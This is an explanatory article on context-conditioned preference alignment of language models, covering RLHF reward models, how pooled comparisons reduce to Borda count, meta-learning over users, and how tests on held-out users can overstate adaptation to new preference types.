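# Does conditioning on context let an aligned language model serve users whose preferences it was not trained on?

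## What is context-conditioned alignment?

Context-conditioned alignment trains one language model so that its answers depend on information about the person asking. This context can be the user's earlier choices, a written description of the user, a group label, or the conversation so far. Developers train the model once, on data from many people, and it then uses each user's context to adjust its answers. People who took no part in the training can also supply context, so the method appeals to anyone who wants to serve them without having had their data.

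The method modifies an older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making a chatbot behave as people want.

### Learning from comparisons

In RLHF, annotators see a prompt and two answers and mark the answer they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how much a person is expected to like it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, built one by removing a language model's final layer, which produces words, and training the rest to output a single number. Developers train a second model, the policy, to write answers that earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behavior.

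The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the data, where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

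### Why one reward fails when tastes differ

The reward $r(x,y)$ does not depend on who is judging, so the formula assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, lists this assumption first among its open difficulties. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators who judge the same pair agree only about 65% of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely carelessness, but some of it arises because people want different things.

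Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and that for each person the reward gap between the two is 2. Each annotator then picks their preferred length 88% of the time. The short answer wins 88% of the comparisons from one half and 12% from the other, which is 50% of the pooled data. Only a reward gap of zero yields 50%, so the reward model scores short and long answers the same, even though every annotator has a clear preference. The policy is therefore not trained toward either length, and collecting more comparisons from the same people wouldn't change this.

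Pooled figures can also hide the failure. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two equally sized groups that favour an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall figure of 0.5.

When the groups are unequal, or there are more than two answers, the shared reward does rank the answers, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how. They call anything that affects an annotator's choice, but does not reach the reward model as an input, hidden context. The annotator's identity is the obvious case. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory: the score of an answer is its average probability of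 beating another answer,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and the probability averages over the whole population. The proof supposes unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, so a shortage of data is not to blame for the result.

Borda count can produce rankings that few people would endorse. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user and three lengths of summary. The paper also proves that direct preference optimisation produces the same ranking as Borda count.

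| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating another length | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary narrowly ranks first, although it has the lowest average reward and no type likes it strongly. This happens because comparisons record which answer a person preferred, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point with a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, that information decides whether they can afford college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out because the majority who find them mildly irritating win more of the comparisons. Siththaranjan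 and colleagues also prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover the population's average utility from such comparisons, however many it has.

Their experiment on real data used a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators had labelled one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then used each model to score a safe answer and a harmful answer to prompts that people had written to trick chatbots. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the model trained on both parts for 25.1%. The hidden context was the instruction the annotator was following, which the developers could have given to the model.

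One could instead change the voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can make the ranking respect pairwise majorities. That may be fairer, but it still selects one answer for everyone, and when two equally large groups have opposite tastes, any single answer disappoints half the users.

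### Giving the reward a context

Context-conditioned alignment turns hidden context into observed context. The reward becomes $r(x,y \mid c)$, where $c$ is the context, and the choice formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1 \mid c) - r(x,y_2 \mid c)\big).$$

The policy can depend on $c$ in the same way. In the example of short and long answers, if the context identifies the user's group, the model can learn a gap of +2 for one group and −2 for the other. A shared reward must use the same gap for both, which was zero in that example.

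The alternative is to keep separate parameters for each user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, object that a single user rarely gives enough feedback to fit such parameters from scratch, so the fit mostly captures noise. The problem is worst for users who arrive after training.

Researchers have tried many kinds of context, most commonly a record of the user's earlier comparisons. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call these comparisons contextual preference pairs, or context pairs for short. The target pair is the new comparison that the model must predict. Users don't have to describe themselves to provide context pairs, but each pair carries little information. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that $N$ either-or choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user, or 32 for five comparisons. In *Personalizing Reinforcement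 Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user from these pairs and condition the reward and the policy on it, instead of showing the pairs to the model as text.

Stated context is more direct, and may be a profile in plain words or an instruction such as "the reader is a doctor". Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, describe each user by a profile of basic values, using a scheme from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They got better results by selecting the values relevant to each question than by putting the whole profile in the prompt, so adding context does not always help. Some models condition only on a group label. The survey by Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in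 Large Language Models*, mentions reward models that receive the name of a Reddit community. Labels are easy to supply, but people within a group differ, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a label implies a standard opinion.

Whatever its form, context can fail in two separate places. Pitis and colleagues make this precise. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward gap between two answers for a user whose real context is $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of that gap, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model infers. Then

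$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\le\; \big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|.$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains even when the model knows exactly what the user is like. The second is the error added by misjudging what the user is like. Stating the preference plainly reduces the second term but may not change the first. For example, a model can be told that a user "prefers dry humour" and still score jokes badly.

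### Each user as a task

Training has to teach the model to make use of context, and the usual way borrows from meta-learning, which means training over many tasks so that a model learns to adapt to a further task from a few examples. Here a task is the problem of predicting one user's preferences. An early version, *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), treated groups as tasks and divided each group's preferences into some that the model could see and others that it had to predict. Later methods do this with individuals. The procedure of Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, is typical:

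1. Pick a training user at random.
2. Draw some of that user's comparisons as context pairs and others as target pairs.
3. Show the model the context pairs, and compute the probability it gives to the user's real choice in each target pair.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to raise that probability, then pick another user.

The target pairs have to differ from the context pairs, because otherwise the model could do well by copying. Written out, the loop minimises

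$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P_{\text{train}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{C,\,(x,y^+,y^-) \sim D_u} \Big[ -\log \sigma\big( r_\theta(x,y^+ \mid C) - r_\theta(x,y^- \mid C) \big) \Big].$$

Here $P_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of training users, $D_u$ is the set of comparisons by user $u$, $C$ is the sample of context pairs, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. All users share the same parameters, so any difference between the model's predictions for two users on the same pair must come from $C$. Singh and colleagues use the same objective but apply the loss to the policy instead of the reward model. Cai and colleagues use the context pairs to update a small set of weights with a few steps of gradient descent, and use the target pairs to train the initial values of those weights.

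The training loop can work very well on the users it samples. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained and tested a conditioned model on the same two kinds of simulated user, equally common, who chose between numbers from 0 to 1 and disagreed about the upper half of the range. A reward shared by both kinds was flat over that half. The conditioned model predicted 75% of choices with no context pairs, about the same as the shared reward, 80% with one pair, and 97% with ten.

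Suppose the training population in the earlier example of short and long answers contains only those two types of user, in equal numbers. Before seeing any context, the predictor with the lowest possible loss gives the short answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If the user picks the short answer in one context pair, the probability that they are a short-answer person rises to 88%, and the predicted chance that they pick the short answer in the next pair rises to 79%. A second short choice raises that prediction to 87%, close to the maximum of 88%. Two comparisons are therefore enough for the predictor to adapt to a person who was not in its training data.

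Suppose a new user does not care about length and always picks the answer that cites its sources. In both of her context pairs, that answer happened to be the longer one, so the predictor treats her as someone who prefers long answers. Given a short answer that cites sources and a long one that does not, it assigns an 87% probability to her choosing the long one, which she will reject. If she had chosen the longer answer in one context pair and the shorter in the other, the predictor would have given 50%, no better than an unpersonalised baseline, meaning a model trained on everyone's preferences together with no information about the user. The predictor still has the lowest possible loss on the training population.

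A real language model starts from many more than two types of user. It has been trained on a lot of text about what people like, and some of that may help it handle a preference for sources that no annotator in the training data had. Whether it does has to be tested, because the loop minimises average error over users drawn from $P_{\text{train}}$, which does not guarantee a low error for a user whose preference differs from theirs. A new person whose preference appeared in training is the easier case. It is still unknown whether a model trained by this loop can use the context of a person whose preference is itself new to predict or satisfy that preference better than the unpersonalised baseline.

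## What does a test on held-out users show?

To test whether a conditioned model can adapt to someone new, researchers keep part of their data out of training and evaluate the model on it. They learn different things depending on whether they hold out prompts, people, combinations of traits or a whole preference type, and the phrase "unseen users" can refer to very different tests. Cai and colleagues use it for people who took no part in training but supply a few preference examples at test time. This includes both people with ordinary tastes and people whose tastes nobody in the training data shared.

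### Three degrees of novelty

Suppose each training user wants short formal answers, long formal answers or long casual answers. If a new user wants short formal answers, the model hasn't trained on her data, but it has trained on data from users with the same preference. It only has to work out which of the three types she belongs to.

Some training users wanted short answers and others wanted casual ones, but none wanted both. The model can serve a new user who wants both if it learned length and tone as separate preferences, but it will probably fail if it learned three fixed types of user.

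A newcomer who always picks the answer that cites its sources, like the user in the earlier example, is a new type.

The line between a new combination and a new type isn't sharp. If formal answers in the training data tended to cite sources, a model trained on users who prefer formality has already learned something about users who prefer sources. Measuring how often the new user's choices agree with those of the most similar training type helps show how new that user's preferences are.

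A test that holds out only prompts includes no new users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls predicting new choices by the people who supplied the training data intra-user generalisation. Inter-user generalisation means predicting the choices of any user in the population. The intra-user test is easier but still worth running, because models can fail it. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to read context pairs from two simulated types of user. It correctly predicted 97% of the training comparisons but only 53% of comparisons on new prompts from the same two types.

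### A random split draws from the same population

The usual way to hold out people is to divide the users at random. Let $P(t)$ be the share of type $t$ in the population that supplied the data, and $A(t)$ the model's accuracy on users of that type. Accuracy on a random held-out group estimates

$$\sum_t P(t)\,A(t).$$

If the developer deploys the model to a different population, with shares $Q(t)$, the relevant figure is $\sum_t Q(t)A(t)$. A researcher who can identify the types may be able to estimate it by reweighting the test results, as long as every type in the new population also occurred in the old one. If a type had $P(t)=0$, the test result does not depend on how well the model would serve it. Barreto and colleagues assume in their definitions that users come from a single distribution, and they point out that in practice it may not represent the people the developer wants to serve.

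A typical test uses PRISM, a dataset in which crowdworkers talked to language models and scored the replies. Cai and colleagues kept the 1,287 participants with at least six conversations and made 20 random splits, each with half the participants for training and half for testing. Their results estimate how well the model would do with more crowdworkers of the same kind, but not with, say, schoolchildren or people who would never sign up for paid annotation work.

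A random split can, by chance, put users in the test set whose preferences are absent from training. If one person in 1,000 has some unusual preference, a training group of 623 people has a 54% chance of including nobody with it. But such users are too few for the model's failures on them to change average accuracy noticeably. Suppose 1% of test users have preferences absent from training, and the model gets 30% of their choices right instead of 65%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.35 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.6 points that Cai and colleagues report for their unpersonalised baseline across splits of PRISM.

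### How three simulated benchmarks make their users

Nobody knows which type a real test user belongs to. Researchers can check how much a simulated test user differs from the training users, because they wrote the rule that produces each simulated user's choices.

Poddar and colleagues built UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about one of these ratings and picks the answer that scores higher on it. According to *CoPL* (2025), a paper that reuses the data, UF-P-2 has two types of user and leaves out every pair of answers that both would label the same way. One type cares about helpfulness and the other about honesty. UF-P-4 has all four types and leaves out only the pairs on which all four agree.

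This filtering limits how well a predictor can score if it ignores the user. In UF-P-2, the two types disagree on every remaining pair, so a single context pair is in principle enough to tell them apart. If the types are equally common, a predictor that ignores the user cannot beat 50%, and Wang and colleagues measured 49.9% for theirs. In UF-P-4, ties aside, the types split three to one or two to two on each pair, so such a predictor can get at most 75% of the choices right on three-to-one pairs and 50% on two-to-two pairs. Wang and colleagues measured about 58%.

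In both benchmarks, Wang and colleagues tested on the same two or four types they had trained on, and only the target prompts were new. A high score is therefore evidence only about those types. The number-choosing experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues, described earlier, has the same limit.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted many more users than a list of four qualities can provide. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts, collected eight answers to each from strong language models, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum

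$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b \, \mathrm{RM}_b(x,y).$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how mixed the users are. When $\alpha$ is very small, one weight is close to 1 and each user is nearly a copy of one reward model. When it is large, the weights are nearly equal and users resemble one another. Zollo and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ both for their 1,000 test users and for a database of 10,000 "historical" users. One of their methods searches this database for people similar to a new user. They also tested on separate prompts, but the test users are new mixtures of the same ten reward models.

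How new those mixtures are depends on $\alpha$, and the Dirichlet formula gives a figure. The share of users who put more than 90% of their weight on a single reward model is about 98% at $\alpha = 0.001$, 82% at 0.01, 38% at 0.05 and 14% at 0.1. (Weight isn't quite the same as influence, since reward models can score on different scales.)

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 PersonalLLM users for *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* and held out half of them, at $\alpha$ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.001, the setting they label "very diverse", the 1,000 training users include roughly 100 near-copies of each reward model, so almost every unseen user closely matches about 100 training users and is not a new type. At 0.1 most users are real mixtures of reward models, but they also agree more with one another.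 A reward model that ignores the user already predicts 94.6% of the unseen users' choices there, so personalisation matters least in the setting with the most novel users.

No value of $\alpha$ produces a new type of user, because every user's preferences are a weighted sum of the same ten scores. A researcher could create a new type by leaving one reward model out of every training user's mixture and giving it most of the weight in the test users' mixtures.

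Wang and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, with 100 training users. They tested their method on 1,000 comparisons from those users and 1,000 from 20 new users, and reported a single accuracy over all 2,000. With the smaller of two base models, the accuracy was 61.3%. This doesn't show how well the method worked for new users, because it could be the average of 72.5% on the training users and 50%, or chance, on the new ones.

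| Test | What the researchers held out | Who the test users are |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | Target prompts | Known types |
| Wang and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Prompts for all users, plus 20 people | Training users pooled with new mixtures |
| Zollo and colleagues | Prompts and people | New mixtures of the same ten reward models |
| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | People | Nearly all known types at $\alpha=0.001$, mostly new mixtures at 0.1 |
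| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | People, at random | New people from the same pool, types unknown |

### Removing a whole type

To deliberately test on a new type of user, a researcher has to remove that type from training. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) do this with languages in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, treating each language as a task. They train on preference data from several languages, leave out the target language, and then adapt the model with as few as 100 comparisons in that language. They report that win rate improved by up to 33.4% over ordinary training on the same 100 comparisons, and that the advantage persisted when they changed the training languages and how linguistically distant those were from the target.

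The split removes a language from training, but its speakers' preferences may still be represented there. Romanian speakers may want much the same things from an answer as French speakers do, in which case the model has to apply a familiar preference in another language. The method also updates the model's parameters with the 100 comparisons, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can use context in a prompt. The paper's theory assumes that tasks are independent draws from one distribution, so its guarantee extends to a left-out language only if that language counts as another draw.

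The same caution applies to simulated types. One could train a model on three of the four UF-P-4 types and test it on the fourth, truthfulness. But truthful answers are often honest ones. Suppose the truthfulness user and the honesty user choose the same answer in 80% of the test pairs. A model that always predicts the honesty user's choice would then score 80% without adapting to the new user. Researchers who hold out a type should therefore report the score a model would get by assigning each held-out user to the most similar training type, and count only accuracy above that score as adaptation.

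A test can also vary how much the held-out types differ from the training types, as Lin and colleagues did with languages. If accuracy falls steadily as the difference grows, a developer learns roughly how different users can be before the model becomes unreliable, which a single score on one removed type can't show.

### Users are the sample

Many comparisons from a few people give a false impression of precision, because one person's choices are alike. Suppose $m$ held-out users each judge $n$ target pairs. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of accuracy between users, $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance within a user, and $\sigma^2$ their sum. The variance of the measured accuracy is

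$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n} + \sigma_b^2\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The design effect is $1+(n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per user and $\rho$ is the within-user correlation. With 20 users, 100 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$. The 2,000 comparisons therefore give about as much information as $2{,}000/5.95 \approx 336$ independent ones. If the measured accuracy is 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.2 points, whereas treating all 2,000 comparisons as independent would give 2.1.

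More comparisons from the same people hardly help. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $m/\rho$, which is 400 here. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound, which contains the same two variances, on how far a model's average loss on a sample can be from its true average over the population. When the number of raters is fixed, the bound levels off above zero however many comparisons each rater gives, and it shrinks to zero only as the number of raters grows. For a fixed budget of comparisons, the bound is tightest when every comparison comes from a new rater. A test of context conditioning can't take just one comparison from each user, because each user must also supply context pairs, but it should still favor more users over more comparisons per user.

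Lee and colleagues tested on unseen users from two datasets. In TL;DR, a set of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, they had 20 unseen annotators with an average of 1,146 test comparisons each. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, those 22,900 comparisons are as informative as about 390 independent ones. In PRISM they had 623 unseen users with about nine comparisons each. This is about a quarter as many comparisons in total, but at the same correlation they are as informative as roughly 4,000 independent ones.

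The figure of 0.05 is an assumption, and the true value varies. Cai and colleagues split 40 Reddit annotators in half 20 times, and their unpersonalised baseline varied across the splits with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.01. But if a model gets 95% of comparisons right for one of two equally common types of user and 5% for the other, the correlation is 0.81, and 20 users with 100 comparisons each are worth about 25 independent comparisons. The sample is least informative when a model serves some people and fails others, which is what a test on held-out users ought to detect. Repeating the split doesn't fix this, since all 20 splits reuse the same 40 annotators.

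To support a claim about new types of user, a test needs a sample of types. Suppose a researcher draws 20 held-out types at random and the model serves all 20 well. If a fraction $p$ of all types were badly served, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p = 0.14$, so at 95% confidence, up to about 14% of types may still be badly served. Getting this bound below 5% takes 59 types without a failure. A researcher who held out each of the four UF-P-4 types in turn, and found that the model served each one well, could rule out only failure rates above 53%. Even that bound is optimistic, because nobody has a list of human preference types to draw from at random, and researchers tend to pick types that are easy to simulate.

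### Why a small gap proves little

Papers often report accuracy on both seen and unseen users, but a small gap between the two does not show that adaptation carries over, because a model that ignores the user also has almost no gap. In the PersonalLLM test with $\alpha=0.001$, the unpersonalised baseline of Lee and colleagues scored 90.3% on seen users and 90.5% on unseen ones. On PRISM, the unpersonalised baseline of Cai and colleagues scored 64.3% and 64.2%, and their own method scored 65.3% and 65.2%, the same gap of 0.1 points.

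A large gap between seen and unseen users is also ambiguous. PReF, an earlier method that fits a set of weights for each user, scored 94.4% on seen users in the same PersonalLLM test and 81.1% on unseen ones. But Lee and colleagues let the methods use 45 comparisons from each seen user at test time and only nine from each unseen user. They also found that PReF improves with more comparisons. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from having fewer comparisons, and the rest from the users being new. A fair test would use the same number of comparisons for every user.

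Comparing PReF with the unpersonalised baseline on the same unseen users is far more informative. The baseline got 90.5% and PReF 81.1%, so those users would have been better off with a model that used no information about them. Lee and colleagues' method reached 95.1%, a gain over the baseline for known types of user. The baseline also has to come from the same test. Wang and colleagues measured 48.8% for an unpersonalised model on their version of PersonalLLM, against 90% or more in Lee and colleagues' test. Lee and colleagues paired each user's favourite answer with the least favourite, which makes the preferred answer easier to pick, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

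There should also be an upper reference: the same model, told the user's true preference. In UF-P-4 that could be the sentence "this user picks the more truthful answer". The gap between its accuracy when told and its accuracy from context pairs alone shows how much it loses by misjudging the user, one of the two errors that Pitis and colleagues separate. With $A_0$ for the accuracy of the unpersonalised baseline, $A_1$ for that of the informed model and $A$ for that of the model under test, all on the same unseen users, a useful summary is

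$$G = \frac{A - A_0}{A_1 - A_0}.$$

$G$ is 0 if the context didn't help and 1 if it helped as much as being told the user's preferences. PersonalLLM users always choose the answer with the higher score, so a perfectly informed predictor would get 100%. With 100% as the ceiling, the method of Lee and colleagues has $G = 4.6/9.5$, or about 0.48, and PReF has a $G$ close to −1. On PRISM, the method of Lee and colleagues improved on the baseline for unseen users by 1.4 points, from 60.2% to 61.6%. We can't calculate $G$ there because real people don't always repeat their own choices, so nobody knows how much of the remaining 38% any model could predict.

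For a new type, the informed model needs the preference stated in words, because the type's label never occurred in training. A second useful baseline is the same method retrained with the removed type included. The difference in accuracy shows how much is lost because the preference is new, separately from how hard the type is to predict. None of these baselines shows whether the model got the preference from the context or used some other cue, which the flip test is meant to test.

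### Leakage

A test on held-out users can still repeat much of the training material, most obviously when users share prompts. Lee and colleagues describe how they split PersonalLLM users but not how they split the prompts. Their seen users contributed about 45,000 training comparisons over 9,402 prompts. If each user's prompts were drawn at random, about 99% of an unseen user's test prompts would have appeared in training with the same candidate answers. At $\alpha = 0.001$, for about 38% of those prompts, a training user with nearly the same preferences as the test user would also have made the choice that the model was supposed to predict. A model could get these right by remembering which of the two answers that type of user chose. A sound test holds out both users and prompts. Zollo and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the test prompts separate from the training prompts.

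Context pairs can also leak from training into testing. Wang and colleagues set aside 100 comparisons as a shared pool and draw every user's four context pairs from it, in both training and testing. The pool never supplies target pairs, so the answers to the test don't leak. But because the same 100 pairs keep recurring, the model can learn that users who pick the first answer in a particular pair belong to a particular type, without learning what they like about that answer. That is fine for a product that gives every new user the same questionnaire, but it is no evidence that the model could learn from a new user's own past choices. Testing that requires context pairs the model has never seen.

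A held-out persona may have the same preferences as the training personas. Many simulated users are language models or reward models prompted with a description, such as an age, a job and a few tastes, and a new job title often doesn't change what the persona prefers. Zollo and colleagues prompted a reward model with 1,000 personas from a public collection and found that a majority of the personas preferred the same answer on close to 90% of the prompts, compared with about half of the prompts for their own mixtures. Most held-out personas in such a collection will like what the training personas liked, so a model that ignores the description will look as if it had adapted. To hold out a preference, the researcher has to remove every persona that expresses it, even in other words, from the training set.

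## Can a model adapt to a new user from text in the prompt?

A developer can give a model context about a user by putting it in the prompt before the question. This text may state what the user wants or list the user's past choices, which the model has to interpret. Either way, the model's parameters stay fixed, so serving a new user requires only a longer prompt.

### Learning to read a user's choices

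Singh and colleagues designed few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) for prompts that list a user's choices. One of their simulated users is a family-oriented 30-year-old from California who loves to travel. Each training prompt includes four or eight of his choices, each written as a question, the answer he preferred and the answer he rejected. For a free weekend, for example, he preferred taking the kids to a museum to going on a bar crawl. The training step then uses another of his choices, about a five-day trip to Mexico, to make the family-friendly plan he preferred more likely and the Cancún nightlife he rejected less likely. Each time training returns to this user, it draws a different set of his choices for the prompt, so the model can't just tie his tastes to one fixed prompt.

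Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate the preferred answers, with the context pairs in the prompt. The result serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the second stage, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid C, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid C, x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid C, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid C, x)}.$$

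The notation is the same as in the earlier training objective, and $h$ measures how far training has moved the policy toward the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is lowest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 if $\beta$ is 0.1. Direct preference optimisation has no such target, so it keeps increasing $h$ when a user always labels a pair the same way. The choice of loss mattered little in the role-play test below, where models trained with the squared loss won 82.6% of comparisons and those trained with direct preference optimisation won 81.3%.

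In an optional first step, the model reads the context pairs and describes the kind of person who would have made those choices. It then answers the question with both the pairs and the description in the prompt. To train this step, the researchers sample several descriptions of a user and treat the one closest in meaning to the true description as the preferred one. They can do this because they wrote the true description themselves.

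Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. For the evaluation, GPT-4o read the simulated user's description and chose between an answer from the method under test and one from the original Llama model, which had seen only the question. A win rate of 50% therefore means no improvement over the original model.

Their most informative test on new users asks for reviews of films, books and television shows. Training users have a taste along one of two axes: they want reviews to be positive or negative, or they want them to be concise or verbose. "Interpolated" users have one taste from each axis, such as concise and negative, and no training user has such a pair of tastes. In the terms used here, they are new combinations. These are the win rates with eight choices in the prompt:

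| Method | Trained users | Interpolated users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Imitating preferred answers (first stage only) | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| FSPO | 80.4% | 73.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 92.3% | 84.6% |

FSPO's win rate is 6.8 points lower for interpolated users than for the users it was trained on. With prompting alone, the drop is 10 points, even though the original Llama model was trained on neither group. The interpolated users must therefore be harder to serve for some reason other than novelty, perhaps because the model has to infer two tastes from the same eight choices. FSPO's lead over prompting is larger for the interpolated users, at 14.5 points compared with 11.3 for the trained users.

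Most of that lead comes from the first stage, imitation, which alone reaches 70.7% on interpolated users. The preference loss adds 2.9 points for them, compared with 14.8 for trained users. The 2.9 points could easily be noise, since the published table has no error margins and only four combinations are possible. Writing a description helps both groups about equally, by 11.9 and 11.0 points. That makes sense if the model can put "concise" and "negative" into one sentence more easily than it can blend two patterns of choice.

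Win rates also hide some failures. In one sample published by Singh and colleagues, a simulated user who likes verbose, negative reviews asks for one of *The Dark Knight*. The model instead writes a long, furious attack on a different film, *The Dark Knight Rises*.

An earlier experiment found similar transfer without language. In *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on choices by three groups who ranked four possible actions differently. They then tested it on a user whose rewards were a random mixture of the three groups' rewards. The transformer earned more reward as it received more feedback over 15 rounds, although no such user had appeared in training. The test questions, however, came from the training set.

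### How much of the role-play result is personalisation?

In the role-play test, users ask for advice and recommendations. Singh and colleagues created 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age group, region and gender. They reported that FSPO had a win rate of 82.6% on held-out users and questions, compared with 63.2% for prompting alone. The win rate was 90.3% for FSPO with a written description and 90.9% for the original Llama model given the true persona.

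The unpersonalised baseline already won 72.4%, so about two thirds of FSPO's margin over 50% requires no knowledge of the user. With the true persona as the upper reference, the score $G$ defined earlier is 0.55 for FSPO and 0.97 with the description. The 0.97 is probably too high, because the model that received the true persona won 90.9% without preference training, and a trained model might do better.

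FSPO's win rate rose from 65.7% with one choice in the prompt to 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, but it passed the unpersonalised baseline only with eight. On these numbers, a new user who has made only two or three choices would get better answers from a model that ignored those choices.

Eight choices do almost as well as the true persona, even though eight either-or answers can separate at most 256 kinds of user, fewer than the 1,500 personas. This is possible partly because the questions also carry information. Only people with a particular trait would ask some of them, so a context pair about retirement suggests the user's age whichever answer they preferred. The model also doesn't need the whole persona. For a 53-year-old travel blogger with a taste for dark humour and an interest in van life, it described someone who values nature, human connection and personal growth. That description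 omits nearly every distinctive fact about her, but it was enough to suggest volunteering in a community garden.

These held-out users come from the same generator as the training users, so although each has an unusual list of tastes, most of the individual tastes probably appear in other users' lists. Singh and colleagues also report win rates of 97.8% and 91.8% on two tests of explanations pitched at the user's level of education, but the easier test has only five levels, from elementary school to expert.

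### Why training users should be varied but consistent

Singh and colleagues borrowed an idea from robotics called domain randomisation. Engineers train a robot in many simulators with different friction, lighting and so on, hoping the real world will fall within the range. Singh and colleagues use simulated users in place of the simulators. The more the simulated users' preferences vary, the more likely a new user is to resemble some blend of them.

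The answers also have to vary, because users can't express different tastes by choosing between two near-copies. The original Llama model's answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means identical in meaning. The researchers lowered the average to 0.71 by having a model list several viewpoints on a question and write an answer from each, and by using several models to write the answers.

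*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) trained models on preferences about risk, social life, time and decision-making. A model trained on 1,000 examples of one type was the most accurate on that type, but its accuracy did not carry over well to the other three. This is evidence against transfer to a new type of preference when the training data lacks variety. Training on all four types gave more balanced results, but that isn't evidence of transfer, because none of the types was then new to the model.

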